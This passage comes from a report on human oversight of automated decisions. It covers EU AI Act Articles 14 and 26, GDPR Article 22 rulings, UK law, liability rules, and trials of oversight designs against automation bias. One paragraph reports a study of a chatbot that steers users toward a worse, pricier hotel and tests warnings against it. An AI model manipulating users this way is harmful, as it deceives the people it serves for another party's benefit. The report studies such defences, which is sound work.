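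Article 14 requires that overseers be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all, but it sets no standard for using this power well. If a system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer with this power reverses a tenth of its answers at random, accuracy falls to 82%.

Finally, an overseer must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This matters most for acting systems, and the safe state is the difficult part. The Ethiopian Airlines crew could switch off the motor that MCAS used, but they were then flying too fast to move the tail by hand. (Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws.)

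For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer would confirm 40% of wrong matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 16%. Their errors may not be independent, however, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may fool both. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

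### What deployers must do, and from when

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it may be dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

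Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A well-trained reviewer with full authority may therefore still have too little time for a proper check, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. The article also does not protect an overseer whose employer punishes her for a wrong override. In the economic models, such a penalty can lead her to defer when the system is probably wrong. McClune (2026) objects in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should meet the requirement for a competent overseer, or who that person should be.

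None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of both articles unchanged.

| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
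| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market, for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption for older systems covers the whole model. If a company lawfully sells one AI stethoscope before August 2028, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting Article 14. The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where other product law protects people at least as well.

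The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help staff understand it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

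Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation may be able to avoid it by having an employee rubber-stamp each one. This is part of Wagner's concern about quasi-automation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case objected that, on this argument, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

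The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the ruling also settled a dispute among lawyers by confirming that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, subject to the exceptions, so the person affected does not have to object first.

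Under the CJEU's test, what lenders do with a score matters as well as what they are allowed to do. This is better than checking whether somebody signed a form, but the test measures how much decisions depend on the score, and a low override rate can also mean that the score is accurate. A lender that approved some low scorers at random would depend less on scores and have a stronger argument under Article 22, but it would probably make more bad loans.

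### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

Courts have since ruled against secrecy in several cases. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had broken the law by not explaining which factors produced a consumer's score of 85.96% and how they were weighted. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court found another credit agency's explanation of its automated decisions inadequate.

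Regulators have also acted where no human was involved. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian whose online application to an energy supplier was accepted, then rejected about a minute later. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating the applicant's score for automated decisions without consent. The authority accepted the supplier's automated screening as necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for giving customers too little information. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated credit card rejections.

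A harder case concerned Austria's public employment service, the AMS, whose algorithm estimated job seekers' prospects for counsellors to consider. The data protection authority ruled against the system in August 2020. Austria's high administrative court ordered a reassessment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) connects the two decisions. A lower court then upheld the system (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025).

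The lower court found the counsellors' role "not merely formal", according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Counsellors could see detailed explanations, ask for a plausibility check and depart from the score, and in some cases had to. Because they meet the job seekers, they may know relevant things that the score misses, and these powers would let them act on that knowledge. But logs from hospitals and coding agents show that how people use such powers can differ greatly from what they are allowed to do. Nobody will learn how often these counsellors would have overridden the score, because the AMS had to delete the data and has abandoned the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

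Meeting the AI Act's requirements will not necessarily satisfy Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that a decision may still count as automated even if the overseer is trained, has authority and knows about automation bias, because the test is whether the score was decisive.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

UK legislation addresses rubber-stamping. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

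The Act is otherwise more permissive than Article 22. Organisations may make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the person affected and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Whether human involvement is "meaningful" therefore often determines which safeguards apply, rather than whether the decision may be automated.

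Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a demanding interpretation in a report of 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee found that having a person present is not enough, and that a reviewer should have the information and independence to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission, practical power and time to act on that view.

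The committee's standard may be hard to meet. In the heart-sound experiment, even participants who had recorded their own answers first often changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the software's. An agency could at least check whether its reviewers see both the original evidence and the score, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body with statutory powers, but these are proposals to the government, not law.

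### Who pays in the European Union

Fines under the AI Act and the GDPR generally fall on organisations, and the GDPR lets people claim compensation for unlawful use of their data. Someone injured by a faulty system will usually rely on product liability or negligence law instead.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury or some other kinds of damage. Opacity would make a defect hard to prove, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient might use this presumption against a manufacturer that made its software impossible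 to oversee.

A patient harmed because a doctor followed defective software can claim from the manufacturer. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by arguing that the doctor should have overridden the software, though national law may let it recover part of the money from her. If she instead overrode a correct output, there is probably no defect, and the patient can claim only from her or her employer. Following the software is therefore somewhat safer for the doctor, although she can still be negligent for following advice that a competent colleague would have rejected.

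The directive offers little to someone who wrongly loses a loan or a benefit payment, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It therefore gives the benefits officer no reason to favor either accepting or overriding the automated decision.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. If a deployer had ignored the instructions for using or monitoring a high-risk system, or had failed to suspend it when required, courts could have presumed under certain conditions that this fault caused the harmful output. This would have increased the legal risk for deployers who let a system that acts on its own keep running when the instructions called for stopping it. The proposal would have changed little for advisory systems, because the Commission reasoned that harm is no harder than usual to trace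 to a person who considers advice and then acts. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on that reasoning, since the advice may have changed her judgment without her noticing.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Courts therefore still decide most claims against operators under national negligence laws, and whether it is legally safer to follow or override an automated decision may differ between member states.

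### Negligence in the United States

American negligence law comes mainly from state courts, which usually judge a professional against competent colleagues. As Dai and Singh's chemotherapy example shows, a doctor is legally safer following software that recommends the usual treatment and overriding software that recommends an unusual one. If most doctors come to rely on a system, following it may become the usual practice. However, the mock jurors gave the AI's recommendation at least as much weight as standard care.

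Another American rule can move responsibility from the manufacturer to the person in the loop. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then supposed to tell the patient what they need to know. If courts treat diagnostic software the same way, a clear warning that the software misses some cases could protect the maker and make it harder for a doctor to justify following the software. The warning would also make it legally safer for her to override the software, at least when the warning matches the case.

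Some overseers face no threat of damages. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions, so a bail judge cannot owe damages for jailing a harmless defendant or releasing a dangerous one. If she leans towards a risk tool's advice because she fears blame, it must be blame from voters, newspapers or her superiors, and a change in negligence law would not affect her.

### Making the enterprise pay

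Mayrhofer proposes enterprise liability, under which a business pays for harm that its activities cause, and the injured person does not have to prove which employee was at fault. A hospital, for example, would pay whether a doctor wrongly followed the software or wrongly overrode it, so neither choice would be legally safer for the doctor.

Making the hospital liable fits the evidence on why oversight fails, since the hospital chooses the software, the caseload and the training. If it has to pay for missed diagnoses, it also has a financial reason to give doctors time to check. In many countries employers already pay for their employees' negligence, but the injured person still has to prove that negligence, which is difficult if the employee made a reasonable decision with an opaque system.

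The proposal would leave some distortions. Patients would still sue more often over a missed illness than over a needless scan, so a hospital might push its doctors towards too many scans, and it could still discipline them for overriding the software. Small clinics would need insurance. The manufacturer would also need a reason to improve its software, which might come from its contracts with hospitals or from a share of the liability. The economic models support sharing liability in some conditions.

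### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act for requiring awareness of automation bias but not a reduction in it. Article 14 places this duty on providers, who control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, staffing and the working environment, which also contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers who treat an on-screen notice as enough would be misreading the Act, which requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers should share the duty.

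They also doubt that authorities could easily enforce it. One wrong decision cannot show that an overseer was biased, and recreating her work as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who check the records for signs such as implausibly fast decisions. The Cigna review times show that such records can be revealing, though speed alone does not prove that a decision was wrong.

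Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, because one more woman would have closed the gap. If the overseer accepts it, nobody can tell from the figures alone whether he or she was biased towards the software or sensibly ignored a small difference.

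A rule that mentions only automation bias may also encourage the opposite mistake. Providers might design systems that express doubt too often, which would lead overseers to reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this as a consequence of keeping people in charge. That is a coherent choice, but the resulting errors would harm the people who receive the wrong decisions.

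A further weakness is that providers can exempt some systems from the high-risk category after assessing for themselves that these pose no significant risk, for example because the system only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to influence it without proper human review. An overseer with automation bias may let the system influence her anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider this bias before claiming the exemption.

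The main proposal is that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that requirements can change as evidence accumulates, without new legislation. The research is currently too mixed to justify requiring a particular design, but referring to it would at least make it difficult for a provider to argue that a warning notice is enough.

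### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price object that the law already requires, encourages or discourages human involvement, often without a clear account of its purpose. They argue that legislators see that machines lack some human ability and add a person to supply it, but overlook that people and machines behave differently when they work together.

American law gives makers of medical software a reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, whether or not she improves it. Some software that advises doctors escapes regulation as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Aviation rules instead discourage human intervention by telling pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, though the purpose of that rule is clear.

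Article 14 does aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This partly answers the objection, but the aim covers tasks that need different people. Someone who catches software errors needs time and the original evidence. Someone who hears a benefit claimant's objections needs to listen and explain, and may be valuable even if she rarely changes the outcome. A test of accuracy would suit the first job but miss much of what matters in the second.

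### Approval before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveys 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rest on the assumption that people can reliably correct algorithms, and that most research contradicts it.

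His more serious criticism is that these policies make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Court rulings support the first claim. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, provided judges keep discretion over how to use them. If judges use that discretion badly, as most bail judges did in the study by Angelova and colleagues, their discretion is a weak reason to accept a faulty score.

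Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. He rejects both a general ban on algorithms and leaving decisions entirely to them.

The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green suggests. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, and the Wisconsin judge may have made better decisions than her tool would have alone. This variation between agencies weakens Green's general claim that people cannot oversee automated decisions effectively, but it strengthens his case for asking each agency for evidence.

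Green's rule would need to allow limited trials, such as the randomised one in Dane County, because the best evidence comes from real use. A laboratory test before adoption would leave out the caseload, the private information and the fear of blame that shape overrides at work. The rule should also require a comparison between the tool and current practice. Otherwise, incomplete evidence for the tool might force an agency to keep unaided decisions that nobody has tested.

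## Trials of design features meant to make oversight work

Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their oversight works. To do that, they would want to know which arrangements help reviewers catch errors. Many trials report only what people do when the system is wrong, so they cannot show whether a feature helps people judge when to override or just makes them more suspicious of the system.

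### Cognitive forcing

Users of a system often settle on a general rule, such as "it is usually right", instead of examining each recommendation. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early trial with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, and the researchers made it miss the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see it.

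When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. People rejected about 36% of wrong suggestions with the ordinary designs and about 52% with forcing, but in roughly half of the rejections with forcing they chose another wrong ingredient.

Across all the meals, forcing made no clear difference to accuracy. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These figures imply that forcing lowered their accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. On these numbers, forcing is worthwhile only where missing the system's errors does more harm than rejecting its right answers.

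Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its software based on staff preferences might choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy mental effort. Their data support this for the complete answer, but people who enjoy mental effort less improved almost as much at spotting the right ingredient (17 percentage points, compared with 21).

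Later results are mixed. Answering first did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against a chatbot that steers people towards a lower-rated, more expensive hotel. In the control group, 50% chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received a warning at the time. When the researchers added a forcing step to the warning, the result no longer differed clearly from the control group, but it didn't differ clearly from the plain warning either, so the forcing step may have had no effect.

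### Explanations

In theory, an explanation lets a reviewer see a flaw in the system's reasoning and reject the output. The EDPS objects that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a system is unreliable in an unusual case, when the reviewer most needs to know.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit from explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to 33%. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The paper cautions that this does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. They did not become measurably less likely to correct the AI's errors.

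In another experiment, fluent explanations did suppress good overrides. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw its recommendations with written reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the study, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when an expert panel thought it should advance. The researchers conclude that the explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

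An agency that tracked only how often its staff agreed with the system could miss this effect. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports agreement of roughly 75% with and without the reasons. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which rejected proposals would have succeeded.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they removed the phrase from the title and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance.

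Explanations may sometimes fail because they draw attention away from the decision being checked. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people who received explanations looked at them instead of the shift plan they were supposed to check. However, they did not accept significantly more advice, and three participants missed the explanations entirely.

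Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts deferred to an AI's skin cancer diagnoses even when the diagnoses were wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. DHInsights reports that explanations from a language model did not make doctors measurably more accurate than the AI's prediction alone, but did bring their confidence closer to how often they were right, which could help them decide when to override the AI.

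These results make the most sense if an explanation helps when the reader can check it against the case. If the stethoscope's software marked the half-second where it detected a possible murmur, the doctor could replay it. She could not check a fluent paragraph about why the heart is healthy in the same way. The trials have not isolated this difference, and simple explanations do not always help. The EDPS cites one study in which they reduced overreliance on difficult tasks, but also an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong advice on antidepressants, accompanied by limited but easily understood explanations, made their choices less accurate.

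### Uncertainty displays and warnings

A system that shows its confidence in each answer can help a reviewer find its errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. It marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and is right on 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. The doubtful fifth contains 80% of its errors. Overriding doubtful answers improves the result if the reviewer is more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but for the other answers the ratio must be more than 39.

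Displaying a system's confidence is useful only if that confidence falls when the system is wrong and people act on the display. In the trial by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and participants did no better with this design than with an explanation alone.

Qazi and colleagues had earlier shown that wrong advice misleads trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they tested a more elaborate warning. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average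 rating from three language models of different families.

The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, faulty advice lowered scores by 11.6 points in the earlier trial, which used different doctors and an older model. This is some of the better evidence for any design feature, because the participants were doctors and the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

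Besides reminding doctors to be careful, the traffic light gives them three further opinions on whether the advice is right, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A doctor who had learned to rely on the colours might check those cases less carefully than she would without the light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a hospital can't tell whether it needs both.

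### Giving advice where it changes the decision

The most accurate recommendation is not always the most useful one. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) extend their earlier work on recommendations in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, using a model in which an algorithm can recommend "hire", recommend "don't hire" or make no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation can move a manager towards the recommended action but never away from it.

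For each applicant, let g be the benefit of hiring rather than not hiring, which is negative for a bad applicant. Let h be 1 if the manager would hire without a recommendation and 0 if she would not, and let c be 1 if she would follow a recommendation and 0 if she would ignore it. The average result is then

result of her own decisions + average of g(1 − h)c where the advice is "hire" − average of ghc where the advice is "don't hire",

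where each average is over all applicants and counts the others as zero. Advice therefore matters only when it changes a decision. Recommending someone she would have hired anyway adds nothing, and neither does advice she ignores. The designer should choose each recommendation for the cases in which it will change her mind, even if it is wrong for other cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm received only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either the role or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

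The "predictive" algorithm was designed to give the best advice based on personality type alone. The "complementary" algorithm was designed to give the best advice on everyone except engineers, because participants already knew to hire engineers. The two gave different advice on one personality type. At least half of all applicants of that type were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. Fewer than half of the non-engineers of that type were good, so the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting all applicants of that type and relied on participants to override it for engineers. Two other versions gave no advice on some personality types.

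| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, silent on two personality types | 78.8% |
| Complementary, silent on one or two personality types | 80.1% |
| Complementary, never silent | 81.6% |

Participants with the complementary advice did better than either a person or the algorithm alone. They also overrode the advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7% for the predictive advice, so the better design had the higher override rate. Withholding some of the advice improved results by 2.6 points for the predictive design but did not improve them for the complementary design. Most of the benefit therefore came from advice that suited what participants already knew.

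Conditions in the trial were close to ideal, because participants had a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the algorithm, had passed a comprehension test, and knew that the algorithm had no information about the role. The user of an opaque system may not know what it has left out, and a user who followed complementary advice blindly would reject good engineers. The designer also has to know what reviewers know and where they go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning this from records of mistakes reviewers made without the algorithm, or by randomising some recommendations.

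### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A simpler way to be selective is to let the system decide high-confidence cases and refer the rest to a person. The reviewer with 400 outputs and time to check 96 would catch at most 24% of errors if she picked outputs at random. If the system marked the doubtful fifth as accurately as in the earlier example, she could check all 80 marked outputs, which would contain 32 of the 40 errors. She could use the other 16 checks on a random sample of the unmarked outputs to see whether the system was failing to mark errors.

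The remaining errors are the ones the system is confident about, and the reviewer would see hardly any of them. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption about oversight that systems will hand over unusual cases. If the microphone slips during a recording, the stethoscope's software may be just as confident as before. A reviewer who sees only hard cases may also lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

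### Planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by giving them known errors. Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software inserts fictional threats, such as weapons, into X-ray images at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS says this keeps them alert and helps them improve, but gives no figures from a trial. The argument is still a good one, because people demand stronger evidence before reporting an error when errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common.

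A few planted errors give only a rough measure of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 30 of 50, her rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Ten reviewers with 50 each would give the agency an average accurate to within about four points, if they saw a fair mix of errors. The figure would apply only while the planting continued, because planting changes how often reviewers see errors. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases and the agency plants ten more in every 1,000, reviewers see eleven times as many errors as they otherwise would.

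Planting errors cannot test for faults that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't measure the false override rate, for which the agency needs cases it knows to be right. In a live system, the software must withdraw each planted error before the error stops a real person's payments.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the approval process for high-risk systems should include randomised trials of whether oversight works, and that nobody should use a system in its tested form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but not such trials. Trials would be expensive for a small supplier, and a trial with one hospital's doctors might not predict how doctors at another would perform. Even so, a trial with planted errors would reveal more about whether oversight works than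 checking that the system has an override button.

### Time, training and authority

The features discussed so far change what a reviewer sees. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight also depends on people's skills and motivation, and on the organisation they work in. They describe three layers of oversight. In "real-time" oversight, a radiologist corrects a report on one patient. In "systemic" oversight, a developer looks for patterns across many reports and changes the system or the way people work. In "compliance" oversight, an official enforces laws and contracts. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar organised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing oversight designs among the ways to find out what works. The framework is expert argument, as is most of the EDPS's advice on working conditions.

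The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each case and warns against targets that reward speed. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because managers prioritised volume. The experiments on time limits suggest, though, that extra time helps mainly if reviewers spend it on the evidence.

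Training has some experimental support. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases the system got wrong, and cites research on industrial process control in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues were more pessimistic about training in general. Experiencing a failure may teach people more than hearing that failures happen. Training on known failures can also go out of date when the developer updates the system.

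The EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to override without fear of consequences. But if an employer penalized reviewers for wrongly following the system and not for wrongly overriding it, reviewers could avoid all blame by overriding everything. The employer would do better to protect any careful decision, whether it follows the system or overrides it.

Holding people somewhat accountable for results may help. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions, some with access to an AI whose advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less, answered more accurately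 and more often admitted they did not know. But because the AI was never right, anything that made people distrust it would have looked like an improvement. Employers also can't reward accuracy until they learn which decisions were right.

### Reasons, feedback and monitoring

Many organisations ask reviewers to record why they overrode a system. The reasons can reveal facts the system lacks, but asking for them only after an override makes agreeing the easier choice. An agency could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

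Written reasons, however, are weak evidence of independent thought. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several choices between two defensible methods, the agent was randomly assigned one to favour. The specialists followed the agent's preference 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These choices were not errors, but someone reading the justifications would probably have thought the specialists had decided for themselves. A judgment recorded before the reviewer sees the system's output is better evidence, though it takes longer to collect.

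Feedback on outcomes could teach reviewers when to trust a system. The best evidence is the reanalysis described earlier, in which explanations were associated with better results when people learned which decisions had been right. Without good feedback, reviewers may learn little from experience. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Feedback can also mislead if it comes from only some cases. The EDPS recommends collecting complaints and appeals from the people a system affects, but people whose claims an agency wrongly approved are unlikely to complain.

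Some faults are visible only across many cases. If a system wrongly rejects 4% of women and 2% of men, a reviewer who sees a few of each is unlikely to notice. The organisation has to look for the pattern, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The EDPS recommends outside audits and random samples of past decisions. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's assessment in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure is hard to interpret without the system's error rate.

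Samples have to be large to catch rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling also finds errors only after they have taken effect, so it protects future claimants better than current ones.

Trials support some of these features directly, while others rest mainly on argument:

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Known drawbacks |
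|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Accepting outputs without thinking | One early trial found more errors caught but no overall gain, and later results are mixed | Slower, more complex to use, may increase false overrides |
| Explanations | Not knowing why the system gave an output | Trials range from a small gain to fewer good overrides | Persuasive text can replace checking |
| Confidence displays and warnings | Not knowing which outputs are doubtful | One positive randomised trial with 72 doctors | Confident or shared errors get no warning |
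| Selective or complementary advice | Advice that overrules what people know | One positive online experiment | Designer must know what reviewers know, and blind followers may do worse |
| Passing on doubtful cases | Too many cases to check | Calculation and argument | Confident errors go unreviewed |
| Planted errors | Declining attention and unknown catch rates | Airport practice and argument | Miss unforeseen faults, need safe removal |
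| More time per case | Rushed approval | Arithmetic, with mixed results from timer experiments | Costs staff time, which reviewers may not spend on the evidence |
| Training on failures | Not recognising errors | Some experiments in process control | Goes out of date when the system changes |
| Protection for careful decisions | Deferring out of fear | Economic models and argument | Protecting only overrides encourages too many |
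| Recorded reasons | Overrides that nobody can learn from | Argument, with one experiment showing their limits | Discourage overrides, may repeat the system's arguments |
| Feedback on outcomes | Not learning when to trust the system | A reanalysis of past experiments, which cannot prove the cause | Often late, missing or from unrepresentative cases |
| Monitoring by the organisation | Patterns that no single reviewer can see | Argument and audits | Finds harm afterwards, needs large samples |
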